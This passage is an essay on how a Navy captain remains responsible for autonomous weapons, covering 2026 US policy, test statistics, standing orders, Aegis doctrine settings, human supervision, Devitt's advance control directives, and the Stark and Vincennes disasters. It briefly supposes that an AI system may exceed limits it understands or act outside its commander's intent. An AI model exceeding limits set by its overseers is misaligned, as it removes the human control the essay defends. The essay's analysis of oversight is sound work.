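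Meanwhile Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants approvals to go faster. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memo on counter-drone systems, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Lawyers should complete a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will give interim approval so that operators can start using a system before its paperwork is complete. (He later issued a "corrected copy" of the guidance, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.)

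There is a good case for this. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay along with the risk of using the system, and a captain who owes the crew protection would presumably rather have an imperfect defence against drones than none. The danger is treating a clearance from one place as good everywhere, because an army base in a desert and a destroyer among fishing boats may count as the same use on a form.

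Hegseth also set up Project Agincourt on 30 September to speed up the military's adoption of autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the project's lead office as the likely centre for testing priorities and buying reform over the next few years. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems expand. They promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Captains should welcome that, but it also means that some captains will be producing the evidence about a weapon while relying on it.

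### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump issued NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on AI. It gives the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy.

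A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) gives one hint of what the revision should contain. Autonomous weapons are to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which presumably means that they must act only within limits set by someone with the authority to set them. The summary also describes commanders at every level as "personally accountable" for making sure that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance. It does not extend this accountability to machines that kill the wrong people.

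In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks the definitions need only an update, though he also describes wide disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions matter to captains because they determine which weapons get a senior review.

### Ultimate human responsibility

Congress may put some of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 repeats the words about appropriate human judgement and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to supply adequate monitoring data and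 keep records of its target selection data and logic. The department would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

A Navy captain already has ultimate responsibility for the ship, so the clause adds little on that point. The practical requirements would help more, because a captain who can stop a machine and find out why it chose a target has more real authority over it. The central record would let captains learn from each other's near misses, but the Navy's handling of its own collision reports suggests that someone would have to make sure captains saw the record.

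The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona pressed for the human-responsibility language (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). According to Small Wars Journal (2026), his amendment would effectively override Trump's memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from decisions to kill. A separate bipartisan bill would also write human oversight into federal law (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, July 2026).

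On 14 July a Senate vote to take up the defence bill failed, 50 to 46. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributes the defeat to a dispute unrelated to autonomous weapons. The House passed its own version eight days later, 216 to 212. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did nothing to strengthen human oversight, so the Senate clause has to survive negotiation with the House.

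Committee staff were still working on a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and both bills expire if Congress does not enact a final version by 3 January 2027. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders might release the finished text within days. It was not yet clear whether the text would include the clause.

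### What 300 clean tests prove

Whatever the law requires, a captain mostly has to take the testers' word for how reliable a weapon is, and a perfect test record can prove less than it seems to. Suppose a system that identifies approaching boats made no mistakes in 300 independent tests, each with one boat. The destroyer expects to meet 500 such boats on its deployment.

If the system misjudges a share *p* of all boats, its chance of passing 300 tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is 5% when *p* is 0.0099, so at 95% confidence the tests rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same answer. At a rate of 1%, the captain should expect about five misjudged boats in 500 encounters.

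Five misjudged boats is the pessimistic end of the range. The true error rate could be 0.1%, or zero. But even at 0.1%, the system would have about a 40% chance of misjudging at least one boat during the deployment. The testers would need about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence.

The tests also need to be independent. If engineers ran 30 simulated scenarios ten times each, and the software responded the same way to every repeat of a scenario, they have done only 30 independent tests. Thirty tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

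Tests in other waters prove still less, because the arithmetic holds only if the boats in the strait resemble those in the tests. Suppose only 15 of the 300 test boats were small wooden fishing boats, which can be hard to see on radar. Fifteen clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of 18% on that type of boat. If 300 of the 500 boats in the strait are wooden, the system could misjudge about 54 of them without contradicting the test results. An enemy makes this worse by choosing the encounters, for example by approaching slowly after discovering that the system ignores slow boats.

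The same problem affects people. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in August 2017, some of the sailors on watch had come from another ship, where they had qualified on a different steering system. The Navy found that they had too little training on the McCain's.

By this arithmetic, an officer's record looks worse than the machine's. A captain might watch a candidate stand 60 watches without a serious error, which on its own would not rule out a failure rate of about one watch in 20. Captains accept this because they have heard the candidate reason through a hypothetical steering failure, and because they expect an officer who is confused by something new to notice and call them. Machines may be able to do some of this, but a captain cannot assume that a system will detect when conditions differ from those it was tested in.

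A flaw in a weapon's software also endangers every ship that carries the same version, whereas a weak officer of the deck endangers only one. A correction can spread just as widely, which is an advantage over people, but an update can also introduce new faults. The directive therefore requires the department to test later changes and check that they have not degraded critical safety features. After a big enough update, the captain's 300 clean tests are a less reliable guide to how the system will perform, because they were run on an earlier version.

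### What the captain still has to judge

By the time the weapon arrives, other people have decided that it is lawful and reliable enough to buy. The captain decides whether it suits the present situation, which means comparing the waters and traffic with those in the tests, choosing who will watch the system, and deciding whether to turn it on. The captain can also report odd behaviour to the Navy. But leaving the system off is a much cruder remedy than withdrawing an officer's qualification. A captain can retrain the officer or put another on the watchbill. If the captain leaves an automatic gun off, a slower human crew may have to defend the ship against a missile.

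The *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, is a useful comparison for judging how much the captain must understand to make these choices well. The experts accepted that commanders cannot all have deep technical knowledge and may rely to some extent on subordinates who do. But they did not accept complexity as an excuse. They assumed that a commander has the same understanding as a "reasonable" commander at a comparable level in a similar operational context.

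Their standard is for command responsibility, the war-crimes doctrine, so it does not decide what a captain owes the Navy. It is also weak because it measures commanders against one another. If the Navy teaches none of its captains how a weapon identifies small boats, a reasonable captain will not know either. That might protect the captain from a war-crimes conviction, but it would not remove the captain's responsibility under Article 0802, which makes no allowance for what other captains know.

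Directive 3000.09 requires the military departments to train commanders and operators to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. A captain needs to know what the system treats as a sign of a target and where testers found it unreliable, but does not need to be able to write its software. The captain should also know what the system does when it loses its radar picture and how quickly the crew can stop it. A fair test of whether the captain understands the system well enough to use it might be to ask for a situation in which he or she would switch it off.

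### The harbour pilot as a precedent

The Navy has long let captains rely on pilots, experts whom they did not train and could not easily replace. Under Navy Regulations, captains pilot their own ships in ordinary circumstances but may employ a pilot when they judge it necessary. Authorities ashore examine and license the pilot, who often gives the steering orders directly, but the captain still answers for a grounding.

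On this precedent, a captain who relies on a machine's superior knowledge should be in the same position as one who relies on a pilot. But a captain supervising a pilot knows enough about handling ships to notice a turn that looks wrong, can ask the pilot about it, and often has a minute or two to overrule the order. If a weapon identifies a target and fires within a few seconds, the captain can do none of this after turning it on and has to do all the judging beforehand.

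In that respect the weapon is closer to the pilot in the Panama Canal. There, as in a drydock, responsibility moves with control. The regulations contain no similar exception for a weapon that selects its own targets. The Secretary of the Navy could approve such an exception, but would have to decide who should answer in the captain's place. In a drydock the docking officer does, but hundreds of people may have designed, tested and approved a weapon's software, and none of them is aboard when it fires.

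## Giving orders to people and setting limits for machines

Captains give many of their orders before anyone needs them. At night, the officer of the deck works from instructions that the captain wrote hours or months earlier. A gun in automatic mode runs on settings that the crew entered before a missile appeared. In both cases, the captain has to guess what will happen and decide in advance how to respond.

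### Standing orders and night orders

Standing orders are the captain's written instructions to the watch officers, who consult them every day and sometimes every hour. In *Commanding Officer's Standing Orders*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that draws on interviews with captains and watch officers, Turner (2006) writes that every set lists the situations in which an officer must call the captain. The orders also let officers act with the captain's authority in other situations, and they show a new watch officer how the captain thinks. Many captains adopt their predecessor's orders almost unchanged, which saves time but may leave the crew following a judgement that their present captain never made.

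Some of the content comes from Navy-wide rules. Under *OPNAVINST 3120.32D*, the U.S. Navy's manual on ship organisation, certain rules count as general orders, and a sailor who breaks one can face a court-martial.

Night orders add to the captain's standing orders for one night and can temporarily change them. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the night orders in force when USS Fitzgerald collided with the ACX Crystal. Before going to bed at about eleven, the captain doubled the distance the ship could stray from its planned track before the officer of the deck had to tell him. He told investigators that this gave the officer more room to avoid traffic and let him "get a little more sleep before the next day".

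Written orders also depend on people reading them. *Opinions of the MIB*, a Navy teaching slide about a mishap, lists the failures of the assistant officer of the deck. The assistant had not read the night orders, checked the radar's calculations by hand or carried binoculars, all of which the standing orders required. The list ends with the assistant's failure to take the initiative to help the officer of the deck, and it is hard to specify in an order exactly what that initiative would have been.

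### "Call me if a ship will pass within three miles"

The Fitzgerald's standing orders told the officer of the deck to call the captain about any ship whose closest point of approach would be less than three nautical miles. Muskegon Pundit's *USS Fitzgerald, Big Ocean Gets Small, Collision at sea* (2017), a blog's copy of a U.S. Naval Institute article, describes a typical night call. The officer reports that a ship six miles off the starboard bow will pass three miles away in 20 minutes, and says they intend to keep their own ship's course and speed. The captain pictures the scene and either agrees or gives other instructions.

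The order in the heading doesn't specify when to call the captain. Suppose the officer waits until the other ship is three miles away, and the ships are closing at 30 knots, slightly slower than the Fitzgerald and the ACX Crystal were. They close half a mile a minute, so on a collision course they would meet in six minutes. If the captain needs two minutes to wake up and understand the report, and the ship needs another three to turn clear, one minute is left. Assume also that traffic is even, so that over a four-hour watch four ships pass within one mile, and four more pass in each additional mile of distance.

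| Captain's threshold | Calls in a four-hour watch | Time to collision at 30 knots | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 4 (one an hour) | 2 minutes | None: 3 minutes too late |
| 3 miles | 12 (one every 20 minutes) | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| 6 miles | 24 (one every 10 minutes) | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |

A captain who asked to be called at six miles would have time to act but would be woken too often to sleep. Being called at one mile would allow sleep between calls but leave too little time to act when there was a real danger.

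The Fitzgerald's captain avoided part of this problem by setting separate limits for which ships to report and when to report them. The officer had to report any ship due to pass within three miles, and to call when it was five miles away or 20 minutes from its closest approach, whichever came first. If the ships were closing at 30 knots, the call would come at 20 minutes, when they were still ten miles apart. The five-mile limit would come first only if they were closing at less than 15 knots. The number of calls would stay at twelve, because calling earlier doesn't change which ships must be reported.

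An early call relies on a forecast, which can be wrong. The ACX Crystal began a gradual turn of about 20 degrees 15 minutes before the collision, so an officer calling 20 minutes ahead would have reported a course that the ship was about to leave. The Fitzgerald then turned ten degrees to the right in the last few minutes, for reasons that nobody explained to investigators. The NTSB calculated that without this turn she would have passed half a mile ahead of the Crystal. The officer therefore has to keep checking and call again if the forecast gets worse.

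That night, the officer of the deck called the captain at 12:33 about a group of ships. More ships later came within three miles, but she did not call him again. When the ACX Crystal was about four miles away, less than eight minutes from the collision, her plotting aid predicted that it would pass three-quarters of a mile astern. She was comfortable with that and planned to tell the captain afterwards. The NTSB thinks that if she had called, he would probably have made her act and the ships might have missed each other.

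Some captains don't rely entirely on being called. In Hudson Institute's *How Could This Happen*, a former captain recalls a monitor beside his bed that showed other ships out to eight miles. At 30 knots, that gives 16 minutes' warning, but only if the captain is awake and looking at the monitor.

Software that applied the three-mile rule would have made every call, even when that meant waking a tired captain. But the ACX Crystal's master had also left an order to call him if in doubt. That order covers many situations that no distance limit would catch, such as a ship with a strange pattern of lights. It's hard to turn into a software setting, because engineers can make software report only the kinds of doubt they have thought to measure.

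### Commander's intent

Orders cannot cover everything, so the Navy also teaches officers to act on what their commander is trying to achieve. Navy Warfare Development Command's *Doctrine* (2001) quotes Lieutenant Commander Knox, who wrote in 1915 that doctrine should let subordinate commanders act promptly on the commander-in-chief's intentions without referring each decision upward. The Navy still takes much the same approach in *Fleet Warfare* (2021), which is "authoritative but not prescriptive", meaning that officers must follow it but use judgement in applying it.

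A commander's intent is a short statement of what the force must achieve and within what limits. A writer for CIMSEC, a maritime security website, explains that the statement can cover who may make which decisions and how to act when no further orders arrive. He passes on advice to write it in the first person and keep it short and memorable.

In the strait with the fishing fleet, for instance, a captain might say, "I want us through by dawn, but I'd rather be late than hurt a fisherman." If nets then block the channel, the officer of the deck can work out that the ship should slow down, although the captain never mentioned nets.

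### Command by negation

Command by negation goes further by letting a subordinate announce an action and carry it out unless the commander forbids it, so the commander's silence counts as consent. The Australian article *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, which uses the Australian name for the practice, traces it to radar, faster aircraft and guided weapons. Captains could once command from the bridge and sleep in a cabin a few metres away. Once missiles could arrive within minutes, no captain could stay well enough informed around the clock, so captains let warfare officers make many weapons decisions in their presence or over a radio circuit.

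The article describes this freedom as limited mainly to defence, where seconds matter, and to routine procedures. A captain may let an officer answer a foreign warship's radio challenge at once but insist on being told immediately afterwards. Officers may get more freedom when the captain has left the operations room, or as the threat increases. An Australian captain never delegates the launch of a Tomahawk cruise missile at a land target, but any delegate may use force in self-defence and tell the captain later.

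The U.S. Navy's older Naval Doctrine Publication 6 defines command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action. Under command by negation, the captain gives up much of the command function and depends on control. This arrangement works only if the captain hears about an action early enough to stop it and the officer understands the situation in roughly the same way as the captain.

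### Permission to fire

Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority on when units may use force. A captain can usually add restrictions for the ship's own officers. Under the US rules, every commander also keeps the right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The rules can't settle in advance whether a fast boat's approach shows hostile intent, so someone has to decide that at the time.

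Weapons control status is a shorter instruction, used mostly for air defence. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

The main difference is that a crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but must wait under weapons tight. The commander who sets the status therefore chooses between the risk of killing the wrong people and the risk of letting an attacker get closer. Officers can apply these terms as they stand, but for a machine, someone must first define "hostile" by things it can measure, such as speed, height and direction.

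### Doctrine statements and automatic modes

On many US warships, the main machine that crews set limits for is Aegis, which connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), designers meant Aegis to cover everything "from detection to kill", and its radar can track more than 100 targets. The crew controls its automatic reactions partly through doctrine statements, which specify what it should do with any target that meets certain conditions.

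A crew might tell the system to fire at anything that is within 15 miles, in an arc that contains no friendly ships, and flying towards the ship below 500 feet and faster than 600 knots. (These numbers are invented, because real settings are secret.) The limits on height and speed should exclude airliners, and the arc protects the rest of the fleet. The captain might add a time limit by ordering the crew to switch this statement off when the ship leaves the strait.

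Each condition involves a choice about which aircraft to include. These conditions would exclude a slow helicopter carrying a bomb but include a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship, unless the crew had added a condition about the jet's identification signal.

The crew also chooses how much the system does without them. In manual mode, people run the engagement. In semiautomatic mode, the machine does part of the work, but a person has to act before it can fire. In automatic mode, it fires when a target meets the conditions, unless somebody intervenes. According to the Australian article, a person programs the Aegis system on Australia's destroyers beforehand either to fire or to recommend firing.

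*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship combat-system manuals, requires them to explain both the system's capabilities and limitations in each mode and how the crew enters doctrine by hand to adjust the automatic reactions. A captain should probably read those explanations before using automatic mode.

Phalanx, the gun that serves as a ship's last defense, gives the captain fewer choices. In automatic mode it assesses radar contacts mainly by how they move, so the captain controls it mostly by deciding when to turn that mode on. The captain also has to consider who else is nearby, because a friendly aircraft may move like a threat.

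### Asking, refusing and disobeying

The Navy uses the word "doctrine" both for *Fleet Warfare*, which officers must apply with judgement, and for the settings in an Aegis doctrine statement, which the system follows exactly as the crew wrote them.

An officer who doesn't understand an order can ask what it means. If the captain says to keep well clear of fishing boats, the officer can ask whether half a mile is enough, or whether the order still applies if a missile is coming. The question may show the captain that the order was poor. A traditional control system can reject a setting that is incomplete or out of range, but it will accept a badly chosen number that is within range.

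An officer must also refuse some orders. Under US military law, subordinates may presume an order is lawful, so anyone who refuses one because of a private doubt takes a serious risk. But obedience is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. The usual example at sea is an order to fire on shipwrecked survivors.

Suppose a captain sets an armed unmanned boat to fire on anything afloat in a particular square mile. A merchant ship then sinks nearby, and its lifeboats drift into the area. An officer at the gun would have to hold fire, but the boat would shoot unless somebody stopped it. Engineers can build in prohibitions, such as a no-fire zone around a hospital ship, but only for situations somebody foresaw. With a machine, the duty to refuse falls on the sailors who enter the settings or watch the screen. The setting may have looked lawful when they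 entered it, if there were no civilians in the area at the time.

The same independence lets officers disobey good orders. The three-mile rule on the Fitzgerald was sensible, but the officer of the deck chose not to follow it, even though she knew about it. Software would have done better that night by following the rule, provided it had a good radar picture. It might not have had one, since the officer had trouble getting the plotting aid to track ships when she first saw them at 12 miles.

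### Is the machine more predictable?

Pyle claims that a programmed system is more predictable than a tired officer, which is largely true of fixed rules. With the same radar data, an Aegis doctrine statement should produce the same result at any hour, and the captain can find out beforehand which targets it covers. People under stress are less consistent. Officers decided to fire when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

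Even with a fixed rule, the captain can predict only how the system will respond to a given set of data. The captain may know how it will treat a low, fast aircraft flying towards the ship without knowing that the next one will be friendly. Predictability also helps an enemy, who can learn which conditions trigger the system and attack without meeting them.

Where a machine is used therefore matters as much as the machine itself. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work in places with little clutter, such as the open ocean, but not in close combat on land. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have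 helped him, but he still wants a person to make the decision.

His experience also supports Pyle's point, because trained people with good information can make a mistake nobody expects. But his distinction between the open ocean and a city street doesn't fit every part of the sea. The strait with the fishing fleet is much more like the street, where civilians move unpredictably and attackers hide among them.

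Learned behaviour is harder to predict than a fixed rule because nobody has written down the conditions the system learned from its training examples. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground vehicle whose sensor reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. In conditions like those in training, a commander could reasonably rely on that number. But the software might mistake every vehicle for a truck in fog, or an enemy might have put out cardboard wheels to fool it, and the reported confidence could still be 95%.

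Captains also have long experience of how people go wrong. They can plan for the chance that a watch officer at the end of a bad night may be slow or reluctant to admit confusion. They don't have the same sense of what mistakes to expect from a system that recognises trucks by their wheels.

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (September 2025), Annett and Giordano wrote that AI systems could not yet accurately interpret intent or judge the moral weight of consequences. They wanted commanders to set the limits of each mission and supervisors to be able to override the system during it. AI models have improved a great deal since then and may understand instructions better, but a system that understands a limit may still exceed it.

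Pyle's argument is therefore strong for an Aegis doctrine statement but much weaker for a boat that has learned from examples to distinguish attackers from fishermen. Treating the two alike just because both are programmed would be risky.

### Advance control directives

Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, has proposed a way for commanders to authorise what a machine does while they cannot follow it. Some systems act too fast for a person to keep up. Others, such as an underwater craft on a long patrol, do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. In a swarm, too many machines act at once for a person to follow.

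Devitt's solution is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would similarly give a machine instructions in advance. The commander would first work through situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down a simulated missile attack until people could consider each decision, or compress weeks of patrol into an afternoon.

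The signed document would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, list who is responsible for each function, and require records for a later review. Devitt thinks a commander who has received only partial information cannot properly take responsibility for the result. Devitt's test for responsibility, which is moral as well as legal, requires that the commander decided freely and could reasonably foresee the consequences. Under Article 0802 a captain would answer for the machine with or without a directive, but a directive would give investigators a record of what the captain knew and authorised.

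The proposal is much more detailed than ordinary standing orders because a machine cannot fill gaps in its orders. Devitt contrasts it with orders to people, which leave them room to judge what will get the job done. No navy seems to have adopted the proposal, and the chapter states that Australia, its case study, has not committed to it.

Its main weakness is that circumstances change after the commander signs. Devitt acknowledges that the medical version has often failed because patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life and it's very hard to discuss every possible combination of illness and treatment beforehand. A large body of evidence shows that such directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. War is at least as unpredictable as illness, and the enemy is trying to upset the plan.

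Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few well-understood functions and will not change their minds about the agreement. That helps when the plan is good, but a subordinate that cannot reconsider will also keep following a plan that has become wrong. In one of the chapter's examples, an autonomous vessel comes across a stranded boat with citizens aboard, and helping them might reveal the vessel's position. A lieutenant in charge of a patrol boat could weigh the danger to the people against the importance of the mission and guess what the captain would want. If the directive does not cover stranded boats, the autonomous vessel might sail past.

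One partial remedy is to make permission expire, as night orders do. A directive could cover one strait for one night, after which the captain would have to reassess the traffic, weather and threat. The captain can also tell a system to stop and call for instructions when something falls outside the directive, though this works only if the system can recognise such cases. Stopping is often acceptable for an unmanned vessel on patrol but not for a gun that is the ship's last defence against a missile, so the captain has to decide beforehand whether the gun should fire when the situation is unclear.

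## Supervising and stepping in

Eventually something will happen that even a captain's careful orders and settings don't cover, and somebody will have to notice and step in. A good officer of the deck will usually call the captain when unsure, but a machine reports only the problems its designers expected, so a person has to watch it.

### What a supervisor needs

To stop a mistake, a supervisor has to know what is happening, have time to act, and have some means of acting. A sailor with a "hold fire" button can't use it well without knowing that the target is an airliner, and finding out after the missile has hit doesn't help.

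In spring 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. A human supervisor was in the car and could have braked. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the car's software could not identify with confidence what was ahead up to six seconds before the collision, and 1.3 seconds before, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But the designers had not allowed it to make an emergency stop, nor had they programmed it to alert the supervisor, so she got no warning from it while there was still time to stop.

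The article recommends that sailors supervise autonomous systems constantly, much as a qualified officer supervises a trainee. This is good advice, but people are bad at following it. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked servicemen to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. A sailor watching a reliable machine has an even duller job, since weeks may pass with nothing to report.

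A supervisor can also watch a system closely but learn little about why it acts as it does. Schraagen (2024) writes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that deep neural networks, which learn from examples, may contain tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and that people can no longer understand how they reach their results. A captain who doubts an officer's judgement can ask for the reasons, but such a network may show the captain only a label on a screen.

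The supervisor must also be able to stop the machine without losing the ship. The ship may not survive if the supervisor holds fire on the Phalanx gun while a missile is approaching.

### Ninety-two seconds

An anti-ship missile flying just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. Radar waves bend slightly, so a radar sees a little further than the eye. The usual approximation for the distance in kilometres, with both heights in metres, is

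distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

For a radar 20 metres up and a missile flying at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres a second, it takes about 33 seconds.

These are the best cases, because they assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it comes over the horizon. Suppose an operator then needs 15 seconds to be sure the contact is real and report it, the captain takes 20 seconds to ask one question and decide, and the crew takes five more to fire. After those 40 seconds, the slower missile is still more than 15 km away, and the ship may have time for a second shot if the first misses. The faster missile hits the ship seven seconds before the crew can fire.

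Raising the radar from 20 metres to 30 adds only about 14 seconds against the slower missile and five against the faster one.

A captain with 92 seconds can decide whether to fire, launch decoys or turn the ship to give its weapons a clear view, but a captain with 33 seconds can at most forbid what the crew or the machine is already doing. The captain has to settle everything else before the missile appears: whether to be in the combat information centre or in bed, which weapons are in automatic mode, who may fire without asking, whether the decoys are ready and whether every console is staffed.

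A ship often has more warning than this, because other ships and aircraft may see the attacker before it fires. The frigate USS Stark had more than an hour's warning.

### The Stark's unused defences

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the Stark with two Exocet missiles while she was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Crane (2019), in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*, reports that 37 sailors died and 21 were wounded. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and its aircraft had been attacking merchant ships in the Gulf.

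Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, released by the US Navy (2018) in response to a records request, reconstructs the evening minute by minute, though its opinions are blacked out. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a radar aircraft passed the fighter's track to the ship at about eight o'clock. At 8:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, stopped in the combat information centre and told the tactical action officer to keep a close eye on the fighter. He later went to the bridge, asked why the ship's own radar hadn't found the fighter yet, and left for his cabin at about 8:58.

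Three minutes later the ship's radar detected the fighter. An operator worked out that it would pass within four miles of the ship and asked permission to radio a warning. "No, wait," the tactical action officer replied. He expected the fighter to fly past harmlessly, and the watch was busy collecting data for a report on it. At 9:05 the fighter turned towards the ship, and at first nobody noticed.

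The tactical action officer saw the turn at about 9:07, around the time the fighter fired its first missile. He told an ensign to call the captain, who did not answer in his cabin and was not on the bridge. The ensign then had to take over the weapons console, but the executive officer, who had come in on an administrative matter, was sitting at it and had to get up. The technician who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet 17 minutes earlier without telling the tactical action officer. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but the tactical action officer never got the message. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second less than half a minute later.

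The Stark fired no weapons. Her Phalanx stayed in stand-by, so it could not defend the ship automatically or otherwise, and she never turned to give her weapons a clear line of fire. Brindel also thought the ship was at a higher state of alert than three people on watch did.

The Stark's equipment had given the watch the most important fact, that a fighter able to sink the ship was approaching. After the radar detected the fighter, the watch had about six minutes before the first launch, nearly four times as long as the slower missile in the example would allow. The officers waited, and when they wanted to use their weapons, they had too little time left to ready them.

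### The airliner that was climbing

After the attack on the USS Stark, American captains in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before they could fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

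Aegis had recorded what its radar detected and many of the operators' button presses. The *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compared those recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, and that it transmitted only a code of the kind civilian aircraft use.

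The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as a fighter. An operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thinks the signal came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment did not follow the selected aircraft automatically and kept receiving signals from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left it. Another sailor then labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

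The aircraft came within 20 miles, the range at which Rogers had planned to fire, but he held off. About 20 or 30 seconds before he decided to shoot, a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The sailor's screen would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air-warfare officer could have checked the report by glancing at the screen in front of him, but he passed it on. The officer later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data meant nothing to him by comparison.

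Rogers had known of a possible air threat for less than four minutes, and had spent most of that time concentrating on the boats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books fell off the desks. The large display could not show altitude. He was using command by negation and left the detailed screens to operators better trained to read them.

The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also saw the aircraft and judged it was no threat to his own ship. Some of his crew were shouting that it was an airliner, but Rogers doesn't seem to have heard this.

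On altitude, the Vincennes was closer to a case of too little trust in a computer than of too much, though people often cite it as the latter. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* drew the natural conclusion in its title, but that lets the designers off too easily. They had built a display that left out the altitude and an identification device that could keep receiving signals from the wrong place. The display also presented a sailor's guess as if it were a fact, so everyone in the room could read "F-14" on the screen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to change the displays and give operators psychological tests.

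The recordings also showed that the Pentagon's first account was wrong. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public that the aircraft was diving. Without the recordings, investigators would have had testimony from several witnesses who sincerely believed the same thing.

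### Did the Navy punish the two captains?

People often say that neither captain was punished, and this is true of Rogers. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against anyone. The general in charge of US forces in the region gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, officially "non-punitive", but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Rogers stayed in command until the following year and later received the Legion of Merit for his time as captain.

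The claim is wrong about Brindel. Sharp accused him of "laxness" in his report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, which adds that the Navy let Brindel and another officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, resign without courts-martial. But the Navy had also removed Brindel from command, both men received letters of reprimand, and Brindel's resignation ended his career.

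The difference has a reasonable explanation. Brindel's watch was unready for a whole evening, while Rogers decided in under a minute on reports he had reason to believe. But other captains could easily have drawn a cruder lesson, that firing on a harmless aircraft is safer for a career than letting a hostile one fire first.

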